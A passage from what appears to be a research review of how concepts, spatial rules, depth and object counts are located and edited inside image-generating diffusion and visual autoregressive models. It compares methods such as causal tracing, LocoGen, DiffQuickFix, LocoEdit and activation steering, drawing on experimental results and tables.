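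The list doesn't depend much on the measure of similarity. An earlier version of DINO gives the same ten layers, while CLIP and LPIPS give eight of them, with other early layers in place of 25 and 28. But the scores are averages, and a layer with a modest average can matter a lot for some prompts. Layer 6 is not on the list, yet the effect of skipping it varied almost as much between pictures (reported variance 0.135) as the effect of skipping layer 18 (0.146).

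Vital layers are the ones FLUX needs for pictures in general, so identifying them helps in interpreting other results but doesn't show where FLUX holds any particular concept. Of the four layers where *FairFlow*'s scores for gender and race peaked in FLUX.1-dev, three (2, 18 and 54) are vital, and the fourth (26) is next to a vital layer. Layer 18 also stood out in Butt and colleagues' ablations, and this overlap strengthens the suspicion that it affects nearly everything in a picture.

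In Stable Diffusion 3, the two sets of layers share only layer 0. The vital layers are 0, 7, 8 and 9, whereas *FairFlow* selected 0, 1, 3, 19, 21 and 22. General importance therefore can't explain all of *FairFlow*'s choices in this model. However, its peaks were less distinct here, so some of those layers may have been poor choices.

Avrahami and colleagues found no simple relation between a layer's vitality and its depth, whereas Yang and colleagues had found that GANs progress from layout in the early layers to colours in the later ones. A diffusion transformer doesn't enlarge its grid as a GAN does, so there is less reason for its early layers to determine the layout. Still, the two examples from FLUX, structure at layer 18 and texture at layer 56, follow the order found in GANs.

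### Models that draw from coarse to fine

Visual autoregressive models provide another test of whether these maps depend on architecture. They build an image as a series of grids of increasing resolution, predicting each grid all at once from the prompt and the coarser grids. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models*, studied two image models, Infinity and HunyuanImage-3.0, and a video model, InfinityStar. They used nearly the same attention score as the work on diffusion transformers, but kept a separate value for every combination of layer, scale and position.

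Jiang and colleagues report that 94.7% of the concept signal they target is in the critical layers of the two coarsest of the ten scales used for images. A map of layers alone was also a worse guide to fine-tuning than one that included scale and position. Different scales use the same layers, so a list of layers can't show whether a concept enters early or late.

Maps of diffusion models can have the same problem. LocoGen changes the prompt at every denoising step, so a layer that matters only in the first few steps would look the same as one that matters throughout. *FairFlow* restricted its interventions to the early steps but didn't compare them with later ones. A map of both layers and steps might be more precise than any of the diffusion model maps described so far.

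Jiang and colleagues' map shows where the models take in a word, since their ten categories include celebrities, brands, weapons and animals, all of which a prompt can name. It doesn't show where the models make one part of a picture depend on another. The results therefore don't show that the coarsest scales hold the rules about what may stand where, even though those scales determine the overall layout.

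| Method | What the researchers change | What they measure | Where it points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing | One layer's activations, restored from a clean run while the prompt stays noisy | CLIP score with the original caption | Many layers of the U-Net in Stable Diffusion, few of them cross-attention |
| LocoGen | The prompt that a few adjacent cross-attention layers receive | Fall in CLIP score with the old prompt, or rise with the new one for facts | Two to five layers, which differ by attribute and, in DeepFloyd, by prompt |
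| Attention contribution | Nothing for the score, then a neutral prompt in the top K blocks as a check | Size of the change that a word makes at the image positions, then whether the concept remains | Few blocks for characters, places and celebrities in FLUX, more for animals; about 12 of 28 for Van Gogh in PixArt-α |
| Skipping layers | One whole layer, left out | Similarity to the normal picture | Ten scattered layers in FLUX.1-dev, four in Stable Diffusion 3 |
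| Attention contribution by layer, scale and position | Nothing for the score, then a neutral prompt at the highest-scoring combinations | The same change, separately for each combination | Certain layers at the two coarsest scales of visual autoregressive models |

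## Where do diffusion models hold rules of position, depth and number?

Most of the searches described so far were for where a word takes effect. Rules of position, depth and number concern the picture itself: where objects are relative to each other, how far away they are, and how many there are.

### Coarse rules and fine rules

Han and colleagues tested how well diffusion models learn rules between parts of a picture, using the sun, pole and shadow task and three other toy tasks. For each task, they trained a small diffusion model without text input on 2,000 to 4,000 pictures of 32 × 32 pixels. Every training picture obeyed both a coarse rule and an exact, fine one. The researchers then generated 2,000 new pictures per task and measured the shapes automatically.

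| Task | Coarse rule | Fine rule | Pictures missing an element | Pictures breaking the coarse rule | R² for the fine rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun, pole and shadow | Sun and shadow on opposite sides | Sun, pole top and shadow tip in line | 30.15% | 1 | 0.85 |
| Two rectangles in perspective | The nearer one is taller | Heights follow exactly from the distances | 40.45% | 0 | 0.83 |
| Two touching circles | Different radii | One radius is √2 times the other | 41.75% | 0 | 0.57 |
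| Two squares | The upper one is smaller | The lower side is 1.5 times the upper | 24.90% | 0 | 0.79 |

R² measures how closely the pictures follow a straight-line relation between the two quantities that the fine rule connects, with 1 meaning no scatter. The training pictures scored close to 1 on the same test, so the scatter comes from the models, not the measurement.

The contrast between coarse and fine rules is slightly less clear than it appears in the table. Two circles with independently chosen radii would almost never match exactly, so the third model could satisfy its coarse rule without learning anything. R² also doesn't measure systematic error, because it can be high when the points lie close to the wrong line. On a measure that combines scatter with systematic error, the squares did worst, at 0.46, and the rectangles best, at 0.11.

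Longer training didn't solve the problem. In the shadow task, R² rose from 0.19 after 200 passes through the data to 0.85 after 400, then stayed about the same up to 4,000. Using ten times as many pictures, raising the resolution, and replacing the 14-million-parameter U-Net with transformers of up to 130 million parameters made no clear difference. Han and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish pictures that followed the rule exactly from near misses, and used them to steer the generator, but this raised R² for the shadows only to 0.90. The classifiers were right just 60% to 80% of the time, even on pictures this simple.

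The paper also offers a mathematical explanation. It divides a picture into patches and imposes the rule that the lengths of the first two, as vectors, must add up to 1. It then proves that a simple network trained in the usual way keeps a constant error on this rule. But the network in the proof computes its output for each patch p from that patch alone:

s⁽ᵖ⁾(x) = −x⁽ᵖ⁾/β² + Σᵣ σ(wᵣ⁽ᵖ⁾ · x⁽ᵖ⁾) wᵣ⁽ᵖ⁾,

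where β sets the noise level, the wᵣ are learned weights and σ is a fixed function. Nothing in the first patch can affect the second, so no training could make this network coordinate them. The U-Nets in the experiments had self-attention, so their failure on the fine rules still needs another explanation. The proof is more useful as a reminder that a rule between two parts of a picture requires some path between them, and that a search for the rule should include that path.

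### One head for the place and another for the shape

Han and colleagues didn't try to find where their models held the coarse rules. Wang, Fan and Pan (2026) carried out the most complete search so far for a rule of position, in *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*. They trained small diffusion transformers from scratch on 10,000 pictures of two shapes on a grey background, with captions such as "red triangle is above blue circle". They tested eight relations: left, right, above, below and the four diagonals.

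The largest of these models has 12 layers with 12 cross-attention heads each, and the caption affects the picture only through those heads. In the first version, the text encoder gave each word a fixed random vector and added a code for the word's position in the sentence, so the other words in the caption did not affect the vector for "above". This model drew the right objects in the right relation in 84% of pictures. Without the position code, it did so in only 21%, because "red square above blue circle" and "blue circle above red square" then consist of the same vectors.

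To screen the heads, Wang and colleagues marked which positions each object occupied in the finished image and which words named a relation or a shape. For each head, they added up the attention from each object's positions to each kind of word and averaged it over the denoising steps. This reduced more than 10 million attention maps to one number per head for each pairing of an object with a kind of word. Head 8 of layer 2 (L2H8) stood out clearly in attention from the first object to the relation word. For the second object, a few heads shared this role.

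L2H8 is active from the first denoising step, when the picture is still pure noise, so it can't be responding to anything already drawn. Its weights show what it responds to instead. Before normalisation, the attention from image position s to relation word r is roughly

score(s, r) = (W_Q pₛ) · (W_K vᵣ),

where pₛ is a fixed code for the position, vᵣ is the word's vector, and W_Q and W_K are the head's query and key matrices. For "above", the score rises smoothly towards the top of the picture, and for "left" it rises towards the left edge. Suppose x and y run from −1 to 1, increasing to the right and downwards, and the scores are −y for "above" and −x for "left". The sum, −x − y, is highest in the top left corner, which is where an object "above and to the left" should go. The real maps combine in much the same way, with the map for "below and right" close to the sum of the maps for "below"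 and "right".

The output of head 8 of layer 2 (L2H8) leaves a kind of tag at the positions where the first object should appear. Head 3 of layer 4 (L4H3) then connects each object's positions to the word for its shape, mostly between steps 4 and 8 of 14. To check that L4H3 uses the tag, the researchers gave it only the position codes and L2H8's output. At the tagged positions, L4H3 attended to the word "square". Without the tag, its attention showed no clear pattern.

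They then ablated the heads one at a time. Removing L2H8's attention to the relation words lowered relation accuracy from 67% to 33%. Removing L4H3's attention to the object words lowered shape accuracy from 90% to 76%. The same ablations at other heads had little effect, so here the screening did predict which heads would affect accuracy most when ablated.

The 33% accuracy on relations is close to guessing, so L2H8 seems to have been essential. The scoring was lenient, counting "above" as correct whenever the first object was more than 8 pixels higher than the second, even if it was also far to one side. Two objects placed independently and uniformly at random would satisfy "above" about 42% of the time and a diagonal relation about 18%, for an average of roughly 30%. By contrast, the model still drew the right shapes in 76% of pictures without L4H3, so other heads must supply much of the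 same information.

L2H8 compares the caption with positions on the canvas, and its score doesn't depend on where the other object is. The model can get "above" right by sending one object towards the top and the other towards the bottom, without comparing their positions. Other layers may adjust the objects to each other afterwards, but Wang and colleagues didn't trace that. The circuit is therefore good evidence about how a model follows an instruction about position, but weaker evidence about rules in which one part of the picture constrains another, such as the rule that a shadow falls away from the sun.

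### The same task with another text encoder

The researchers repeated the training with T5 as the text encoder. T5 computes each word's vector from the whole caption, so the vector for "circle" can also encode that a square should be above it. On captions in the training format, this version was about as accurate as the first. But when the researchers repeated the screening that had found L2H8, they found no clear relation head.

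Wang and colleagues masked one word of the caption at a time to find where the model got the relation from. Masking the relation word made hardly any difference. Masking the first shape word lowered relation accuracy by 15%, and masking the second lowered shape, binding (giving each shape its own colour) and relation accuracy by 50%. The model got the relation mainly from the second shape word.

They confirmed this by changing the word's vector directly. They treated the vector for the second shape as a sum of parts for its shape, its colour, the first shape and the relation, and estimated each part by linear regression. The relation accounted for about 12% of the variance in the T5 vectors and about 21% after the image model's own first transformation of the text, so training had apparently strengthened this part. Subtracting the part for "lower left" and adding three times the part for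 "lower right" moved the objects accordingly, without changing their shapes or colours.

The researchers then searched the weights for heads that would turn this relation part into a smooth gradient across the canvas. They computed each head's map from the position codes and relation vectors, without generating images, and compared it with an ideal gradient in the right direction. The clearest match was head 7 of layer 3. So the T5 version also uses a gradient to place objects, but produces it in a different head and from a different word.

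The difference appears when the wording changes slightly. The table gives relation accuracy for the largest models, including a third version that uses a CLIP text encoder.

| Form of the caption | Random word vectors | T5 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| "square is above circle" (as in training) | 84.3% | 80.8% | 75.9% |
| "square is above the circle" | 86.2% | 49.8% | 78.2% |
| "square above circle" | 82.3% | 60.8% | 76.2% |
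| "square above the circle" | 84.2% | 40.0% | 76.8% |

Adding "the" to prompts in the training format lowered the T5 version's accuracy by 31 percentage points. The model still drew the right shapes in the right colours, but on average it placed the first object about 34 pixels further left relative to the second, in pictures 128 pixels wide. Wang and colleagues explain that "the" shifts T5's vector for the following shape word, partly in directions that the image model uses to determine the relation.

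They also suggest that reading everything from one word makes a circuit fragile. The CLIP version is a counterexample. It also takes the relation mainly from the second shape word, and masking the relation word has little effect, yet it handles "the" without trouble. The fragility must therefore also depend on how far the encoder's vectors move when the wording changes.

Two models with the same architecture and training pictures can thus perform a task about equally well but hold the rule for it in different places. Someone who wanted "left" to mean "right" could change how L2H8 responds to the word "left" in the first model. The same kind of change would probably have little effect in the T5 version, which hardly uses that word. An editor therefore can't infer where a rule is held from how well a model follows it, and a location found in one model may not apply to a similar one.

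These circuits come from toy models, and the evidence from larger models is much more limited. Wang and colleagues also examined PixArt-Sigma, a public model trained on ordinary pictures, and found that it followed spatial instructions to a useful degree for only 8 of 30 pairs of objects. For "A dog is on the left of a human", masking words showed that the model got the relation mostly from the relation word and partly from the nouns. Their search of the weights identified three heads, but they report no ablation of them, so these are only candidate locations.

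### Depth

Captions usually mention where things are only in passing and almost never state how far each pixel is from the viewer, yet generated scenes often look consistent in depth. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2023), one of the earlier studies of scene geometry inside a diffusion model, looked for representations of depth in Stable Diffusion v1.4.

They generated pictures, kept 617 of suitable quality and used a separate network, MiDaS, to estimate a depth map for each. Then they trained a linear probe on each of the U-Net's 16 self-attention layers at each of 15 denoising steps. The probe applies the same weights W to the activations a at every position and enlarges the result to the size of the picture:

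predicted depth = enlarge(W a).

A probe this simple has little capacity to compute depth by itself. At the last step, probes on layers in the enlarging half had an average error of 0.47, compared with 0.95 for the best probe on a network with random weights. The trained network's error had already fallen to 0.53 by step 5, although the picture then still looks like noise to a person. In one example, a hotel room, MiDaS couldn't recover the layout from the partly denoised picture until step 11.

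Probes on convolutional layers did worse. They improved only where the grid had shrunk to 8 × 8, so that a single filter covered a large part of the scene.

To test whether the model uses the information the probes read, Chen and colleagues shifted each depth map 90 to 120 pixels both horizontally and vertically, in pictures 512 pixels wide. They adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the probe's prediction matched the shifted map, then let the model finish the picture from the same noise and prompt. Over 1,855 attempts, the median error between the new picture's depth and the shifted map was 0.63, compared with 1.02 for the original pictures. A similar change to the foreground object's outline raised its typical overlap with the intended outline from 0.46 to 0.69, where 1 is a perfect match.

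The intervention shows that the model uses depth information in a form close to what the probes read, but it doesn't identify a particular layer. The researchers changed all 16 self-attention layers together because that worked better for depth. For the foreground, they changed only the enlarging half, where the probes had done better in the early steps, and they don't report results for the same change in the shrinking half. Comparing the two halves would have tested whether interventions work better where probes read the information more accurately.

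The results are more specific about time. Changing the first three steps was enough for depth and the first five for the foreground, and changing more steps didn't help further. Changes at late steps could not move an object effectively. A search for rules that depend on depth should therefore probably start with the early steps, whichever layers it covers.

Depth alone is a property of a scene, and it becomes part of a structural rule only when something else has to follow from it, such as objects looking smaller when they are further away. In a few examples, Chen and colleagues inserted a second object into the depth map and moved it further back. One such object did shrink, but the researchers had already made its outline smaller in the map they asked for, so this doesn't test the rule about size. In two other examples, the inserted object became blurred as it moved back, as it would in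 a photograph focused on something nearer. The depth map contains no instruction about blur, so the generator must have linked the two. With so few examples, it's hard to know how reliable the link is, but researchers could measure it with the same intervention by changing the depth, x, and recording the sharpness, y, over many pictures.

### Number and the initial noise

Unlike depth, number can be stated exactly in a prompt. Models still often get it wrong, which is why Basu and colleagues did no causal tracing for count. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied these errors in *Demystifying Numerosity in Diffusion Models*, using simplified pictures made by pasting 1 to 50 copies of a line drawing onto a grey background. They fine-tuned three public models on these pictures, the largest being FLUX.1-dev, with 12 billion parameters.

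None of the models drew the exact number in more than 23% of pictures. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 500,000 pictures didn't help consistently, and neither did using a larger model. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the limitation is inherent in diffusion models. That goes beyond the evidence, because they trained only small additions to the existing weights, for 10,000 steps. A model trained differently from the start might do better.

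Their more useful finding is that the random noise from which generation starts largely determined where objects stood and strongly influenced how many there were, while the text determined which objects appeared. With a fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev, they combined each of 100 noise samples with the same 3,000 prompts, covering 30 kinds of object and all the numbers from 1 to 50. For a given noise sample, objects appeared in nearly the same places whatever the prompt asked for. When the prompts requested 30 to 50 objects, about half of the pictures from each noise sample had counts clustered around a number particular to that sample.

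The researchers then put the desired layout into the noise. They chose one box for each object requested in the prompt, altered the noise inside each box, and trained the model on this kind of noise. The table shows how often the number of objects was exactly right.

| What the model received | 1–10 objects | 10–20 | 20–30 | Over 30 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary noise | 77.8% | 19.0% | 3.0% | 3.8% | 20.0% |
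| A prompt that lists every object separately | 83.3% | 30.0% | 8.0% | 7.6% | 25.8% |
| A smooth bump added to the noise at each box | 86.7% | 62.0% | 30.0% | 12.4% | 39.2% |
| The same noise sample in every box | 95.6% | 97.0% | 87.6% | 63.8% | 81.0% |
| Noise reduced to a tenth of its strength in each box | 87.8% | 94.9% | 96.2% | 75.0% | 85.3% |

In more natural pictures with two to six objects, the best of these methods raised exact accuracy from 74.8% to 86.3%.

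These improvements show how readily the model follows a layout in its starting noise, not that it learned to count. The program that drew the boxes did the counting, and the model only had to put one object in each. This tendency to follow the noise may be stronger here than in the public version of FLUX.1-dev, because Zhao and colleagues believe that their fine-tuning increased it.

This creates an unusual problem for localisation. The initial noise is an input, so an editor can't change it permanently by rewriting weights. The layout in a GAN also depends on random input, but that input enters through particular layers, which Yang and colleagues could change one group at a time. A diffusion model receives its noise as the picture itself, and every layer works on the result. Methods such as *FairFlow*'s also start both runs from the same noise, which is sensible for studying words but holds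 constant the factor that most affects the number of objects.

The network must still contain something that turns patterns in the noise into object positions. A researcher could look for it by running the same prompt from two different noise samples and copying activations from one run to the other at a single layer and step. If the objects moved to the positions they had in the first run, the layout would have passed through that layer. Zhao and colleagues didn't try this, and their results leave open whether a few layers mostly determine the layout.

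### Number words above ten

Number words have some effect on large quantities, even though FLUX.1-dev rarely gets them exactly right. After fine-tuning on 5,000 pictures, with ordinary noise, the model came within two of the requested number every time for requests up to ten, 75% of the time for 10 to 20 objects, 46% for 20 to 30 and 21% above 30. The average error above 30 was about 7.6 objects, so a request for 45 still produced many more objects than a request for 12.

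Before fine-tuning, the model's count was off by an average of 26.5 when the prompt asked for more than 30 objects. These prompts asked for about 40 on average, so if the model always drew too few, it drew only about 14 on average. It seems to have treated a number like "forty-five" almost the same as the word "many".

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the models could recognise the number of objects in a picture. They added noise to a picture of rabbits, tried every caption from "1 rabbit" to "50 rabbits", and took the caption that gave the most accurate noise prediction as the model's answer. The original model's answers clustered around 14 for smaller groups and around 30 for larger ones. Fine-tuning made the answers more precise for groups of fewer than ten, but not for large groups. The model therefore has trouble identifying which number fits a finished picture, as well as placing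 objects on the canvas.

Other models show a similar decline at smaller numbers. In a 2025 test in which people counted the objects, GPT-4o's image generator always produced the right number when asked for up to three, but did so only 57.5% of the time for six and 12.5% for ten.

A network could produce this behaviour without a separate representation of each number, such as 37. It could use a single internal quantity that grows more and more slowly as the requested number rises, and that makes objects more likely wherever the noise favours them. Counts would then be nearly right for small requests and only roughly right for large ones, with the remaining variation due to the noise. Such a quantity might be easy to locate and strengthen, but strengthening it would produce more objects without determining the exact number.

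The feature tracing in *DifFRACT* is the right kind of tool for looking for a quantity that represents "more" or "fewer" objects. To test a trace, Mazur and colleagues multiply a feature's activation by the same factor at every position, normally throughout denoising. This test is better suited to that kind of quantity than to an exact number, which depends on how many separate places become objects.

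The method did well in a comparison that involved choosing where to intervene. Mazur and colleagues tested it on a colour prior in FLUX.1-schnell, meaning the model's tendency to give an object its usual colour whatever colour the prompt specifies. With the same number of features changed, those selected from the trace corrected the colour more often than the target feature alone, and destroyed the object less often than features selected because they were active at the same time. The people who judged the pictures did not know which ones had been altered. This is evidence that tracing can improve an intervention, but it comes from colours and temporary changes to activations, not from number or edits to weights.

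### What is there to locate when a rule is half learned?

A model can partly learn a rule in several ways, and each requires a different search for where the model holds the rule. The shadow model applies its fine rule to every picture, but only loosely. FLUX.1-dev follows number words well up to about ten and only roughly beyond that. PixArt-Sigma follows spatial instructions for some pairs of objects but not for others.

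In the shadow model, one could look for the part that makes the shadow longer when the sun is lower. Ablating it should leave shadows whose length no longer depends on the sun's height. The remaining scatter in shadow length may have no single location, because it could be the sum of small errors from many layers. An edit at the layer where the rule was found might correct shadows that are all 10% too short, but it couldn't remove random errors that arise in other layers.

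For large numbers, a search should compare requests that the model treats differently. Changing "twelve" to "forty" probably changes the activations, but changing "forty" to "forty-one" may not change them in any way that affects the picture. If so, an editor has nothing to find, and correcting the count means adding an ability to the model.

Restricting the search to cases the model gets right avoids some of these problems, but the location found may then hold only for those cases. For example, the heads that put a dog to the left of a human in PixArt-Sigma might have no effect on a pair of objects that the model always arranges the same way.

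Accuracy scores can also show which part of a task a model has failed to learn. Wang and colleagues trained smaller versions of their first model, the one with random word vectors. They counted a relation as correct only if both objects also had the right shape and colour, so dividing the relation accuracy by the accuracy for both objects' shape and colour gives the share of correctly drawn pairs that are also correctly placed.

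| Model | Both objects correct | Relation also correct | Share of correct pairs in the right relation | Relation head found? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 85.5% | 84.3% | 99% | yes |
| Second | 83.8% | 82.8% | 99% | yes |
| Third | 50.8% | 48.9% | 96% | yes |
| Smallest | 19.5% | 9.0% | 46% | no |

The third model has learned the rule of position almost perfectly. Its relation accuracy is only half what it should be because it often fails to draw the right objects. The researchers found an attention head for the position rule.

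The smallest model is harder to explain. When it draws the right objects, it places them correctly 46% of the time, better than the roughly 30% expected from random placement. Some part of the network must be using the relation word, but the screening found no head that specialises in it. The influence may be spread over several heads, each too weak to stand out. If so, editing only one of them would have little effect.

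## Do edits to image generators work best at the located layers?

Few studies of diffusion models have compared an edit at the located layers with the same edit elsewhere, and nearly all the edits concern styles, objects, faces or facts. The clearest result in favour of localisation comes from the text encoder of Stable Diffusion v1.4.

### One matrix in the text encoder

In 2023, Basu and colleagues used causal tracing to identify the encoder's first self-attention layer, at the last token of the subject, and designed an edit called DiffQuickFix for that layer. DiffQuickFix changes only the layer's output matrix, W, which turns the information gathered by attention into the layer's result. It leaves the query, key and value matrices unchanged.

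The user supplies pairs of captions, for example one that names Van Gogh and a neutral one to replace it. For pair i, kᵢ is the vector that reaches the output matrix at the last token of the original subject, and vᵢ is what the old matrix, W′, returns for the replacement. The new matrix minimises

Σᵢ ‖Wkᵢ − vᵢ‖² + λ‖W − W′‖²,

where the second term penalises large changes to the weights. Because W acts linearly, there is an exact solution:

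W = (λW′ + Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ)(λI + Σ kᵢkᵢᵀ)⁻¹.

For a single pair, this simplifies to

W = W′ + (v − W′k)kᵀ / (λ + ‖k‖²).

This is a rank-one edit like the one for GANs, except that its direction is k instead of C⁻¹k. It requires no statistics about the layer's other inputs, but without them it can't protect common inputs. The output for k moves a fraction ‖k‖²/(λ + ‖k‖²) of the way to v. For example, if k has length 1 and λ is 0.25, the output moves 80% of the way. As with the GAN edit, inputs that overlap with k change too, so removing one painter could also affect a painter whose name has a similar vector.

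Basu and colleagues edited five styles, five objects and five facts, including the names of the British monarch and the England Test cricket captain. Each edit took less than a second. They measured the results with CLIP scores.

| Edit | What the picture should match | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updating facts | The outdated answer, such as Donald Trump as US president | 0.28 | 0.23 |
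| Updating facts | The new answer, such as Joe Biden | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Removing 50 artists' styles at once | The artist named in the prompt | 0.29 | 0.21 |

The final score of 0.21 is about the same as the 0.22 for pictures of the wrong person, which suggests that little of the styles remained, although the captions differ. Scores barely changed for concepts that an edit wasn't meant to affect, such as Monet's style after Van Gogh's was removed.

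Basu and colleagues then tried the edit at the encoder's other 11 self-attention layers. Averaged over objects, styles and facts, the CLIP score for the original concept fell when they edited layer 0 but stayed high when they edited any of layers 1 to 11. In their examples, editing a later layer produced pictures much like the unedited model's. Causal tracing had therefore located the only one of the 12 self-attention layers where this edit worked. The researchers did not try the feedforward layers, which would have needed a different edit.

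However, layer 0 may suit this edit simply because it comes first, before information about the name has spread to later tokens. So it might be the best place to redirect a name even if the model turns the name into a style mainly in later layers.

Some of the edit's failures suggest that it redirects names rather than removing knowledge. The edit suppressed Van Gogh's style for the misspelling "van gog" and for "Dutch artist with one ear", but "Starry Night painting" still produced it. In another test, an edit replaced the Eiffel Tower with the Taj Mahal, but the Eiffel Tower still appeared when the prompt described the scenery of Paris.

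The Paris example is more relevant to structural rules. The prompt didn't ask for the tower, and the model added it because it belongs in such a scene. The edit changed what the model draws for the words "Eiffel Tower", but not its tendency to put the tower in Paris.

### Key and value matrices in the U-Net

In 2024, Basu and colleagues applied a similar formula to the cross-attention layers that LocoGen had selected. Their method, LocoEdit, changes the key and value matrices, so that the layer responds to "Van Gogh" as it used to respond to "a painting". Let each row of X be the text vector for the last subject token of an original prompt, and let the rows of X′ be the corresponding vectors for the replacement prompts. With Ŵ as the old key or value matrix, the new one minimises

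‖XW − X′Ŵ‖² + λ‖W − Ŵ‖²,

which gives

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹(XᵀX′Ŵ + λŴ).

The researchers set λ to 0.01 for every model. The edit worked on Stable Diffusion v1.5 and v2.1, OpenJourney and SD-XL. It lowered the CLIP scores for styles more in v1.5 and OpenJourney than in the other two models, but updated facts about equally well in all four.

LocoGen's search gives a neutral prompt to the same layers that this edit changes, so it nearly tests the edit in advance. If the edit matched its targets exactly, the edited token would have the same keys and values as in the search. The search is therefore a sensible guide to where to make this edit, but success here is little evidence of whether its locations would suit a different kind of edit.

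The only comparison with other layers is an edit to all the cross-attention layers at once. In a few example pictures, that broader edit gave wrong results for some objects and facts that the localised edit handled correctly. Basu and colleagues give no scores for this comparison, and they did not apply LocoEdit to a group of layers that LocoGen ranked low. LocoGen's scores suggest that such a group would have done worse, because changing the prompt there had less effect.

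On Stable Diffusion v1.5, LocoEdit was about as good at removing styles as DiffQuickFix, which edits the text encoder instead of the U-Net. LocoEdit was better at updating facts and slightly worse at changing objects. The researchers also measured CLIP scores, here on a scale of 0 to 100, for 320 ordinary prompts, such as ones describing an object in a forest or a city.

| Editing method | After a style edit | After an object edit |
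|---|---|---|
| No edit | 30.04 | 30.04 |
| DiffQuickFix | 29.61 | 29.32 |
| LocoEdit | 29.99 | 29.40 |

Both methods did little damage by this measure, so two different locations, found by different methods, can both work well for editing the same concept. This makes sense because information about Van Gogh's name passes through the text encoder and then the cross-attention layers, and an edit can redirect it at either stage.

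When Basu and colleagues applied LocoEdit to DeepFloyd at the layers that LocoGen had found for particular prompts, the pictures no longer made sense.

The researchers attribute LocoEdit's failure to the way T5 spreads information about the subject to later tokens. LocoGen replaced the vectors of the entire prompt, whereas LocoEdit redirected only the last subject token. They expect that redirecting every token could destroy too much other information. If this explanation is right, LocoGen found suitable layers but LocoEdit made the wrong change there. Either way, finding layers where one intervention worked did not guarantee that an edit there would succeed.

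Basu and colleagues also looked for individual neurons within the located layers of Stable Diffusion v1.5. They ranked 1,280 neurons by how strongly their activity differed between prompts with and without a particular artist's name, then switched off the top 30, 50 or 100. Switching off more neurons removed more of the style but also reduced picture quality. They did not compare this with switching off the same number of random neurons, so the test doesn't show how much the ranking helped.

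### Training some blocks of a diffusion transformer

Changing a matrix by formula is quick, but it can only make changes the formula describes. Fine-tuning trains the model further on new examples, so it can make a wider range of edits. *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* tested whether fine-tuning PixArt-α, which has 28 blocks, works better when limited to the located blocks.

One task was to teach the model a new subject, such as a particular dog, from a few photographs and a made-up word for it. The researchers located the blocks that contribute most to the word "dog", trained nine of them, and compared the result with training the whole model. The model with nine trained blocks followed prompts such as "in origami style" more closely, kept other breeds, such as huskies and golden retrievers, more distinct from the new dog, and had a better FID.

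The other task was to make the model forget a style. For this, they trained five blocks on pictures x that the model had generated from neutral prompts, but gave each picture a caption c∗ that named an artist. The training minimises

E‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, c∗, t)‖²,

where xₜ is the picture with noise added, ε is that noise and ε̂ is the model's prediction of it. The model thus learns to respond to the artist's name as if the prompt had asked for an ordinary painting.

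The test covered the 30 artists whose styles the model reproduced best. After 200 training steps, the localised version removed the styles about as well as full training and did less damage to other styles and to general picture quality. It was also 15–20% faster and used about 30% less memory.

In both tasks, the researchers compared the located blocks only with the whole model. Any other five blocks would also have saved time and memory, and might have limited the damage too, because training all 28 blocks for the same number of steps allows more of the model to change. Training five random blocks of PixArt-α would have shown whether the location mattered or just the number of blocks. For GANs, Wang and colleagues found that limiting an edit to one layer lost its advantage once the training examples were more varied.

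### Choices that the prompt leaves open

Most of these methods locate something that the prompt names. But a prompt such as "a photo of a person" doesn't specify the person's age or gender, so the model has to determine them some other way. In *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026) looked for the layers involved in such choices. This is closer to finding a structural rule, because the prompt contains no word to trace.

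They generated pictures from prompts that didn't specify the attribute and labeled them with a separate classifier. Then they trained a linear probe on each layer's activations, averaged over the picture, to predict the label. In Stable Diffusion v1.5, probes after self-attention layers were generally more accurate than probes after cross-attention layers, and the most accurate were around the middle of the U-Net.

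The researchers then used the probes for activation steering, which means adding a fixed vector to a layer's activations while the model generates a picture. If w is the probe's weight vector and H is the layer's activations, the change is

H′ = H + αs, with s = w / ‖w‖.

The number α sets the strength of the push, which was applied at two to four of the self-attention layers with the best probes. The push began after the first 15 denoising steps because the probes were less accurate during those steps.

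The measure of bias, called the fairness discrepancy, is the distance between the actual shares of each group and equal shares. For two genders, it is 0 for an even split, about 0.57 for a 90:10 split and 0.71 if everyone has the same gender. Each batch of pictures was steered in a randomly chosen direction, with the aim of an even split overall. A low score therefore shows that the steering works reliably, not that the model has learned to produce an even split on its own.

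The researchers also fine-tuned the model with low-rank adaptation, which trains a small added change to the weights of selected layers.

| Change to Stable Diffusion v1.5 | Gender | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 |
| Steering after cross-attention | 0.365 | 0.612 | 0.428 |
| Steering after self-attention | 0.085 | 0.273 | 0.298 |
| Fine-tuning cross-attention | 0.535 | 0.681 | 0.449 |
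| Fine-tuning self-attention | 0.463 | 0.770 | 0.524 |

Steering was much more effective after self-attention than after cross-attention in the same blocks, as the probes had suggested. Fine-tuning the self-attention layers worked better than fine-tuning the cross-attention layers only for gender. For age, it left the model slightly more biased than before. A location that works well for steering can therefore be a poor one for fine-tuning, even when the goal is the same.

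The paper is inconsistent about which layers it fine-tuned in its main comparison. Its supplement says that for gender and age it fine-tuned the layers used for steering, which are all self-attention layers. But the scores in the main comparison are identical to those for cross-attention.

### Located layers against random ones

Zaleska and colleagues also compared located layers with random ones. For steering, they gave SD-XL the prompt "a photo of the USA president", which usually produces a picture of Donald Trump, Barack Obama or Joe Biden. They steered 100 pictures towards Obama, using different sets of the model's 70 self-attention layers.

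| Layers steered | Pictures that showed Obama | Similarity to the original picture |
|---|---|---|
| 20 with the best probes | 83% | 0.893 |
| 20 random | 51% | 0.932 |
| All 70 | 91% | 0.779 |

Steering the located layers was far more effective than steering random ones, and it changed the pictures much less than steering all 70 layers did. Steering random layers preserved the original pictures best, but that may be because it had less effect. Steering them harder might have produced more Obamas and also more damage. It probably wouldn't have made them work as well as the located layers, because in the paper's examples, strong steering at random or low-ranked layers badly degraded the pictures.

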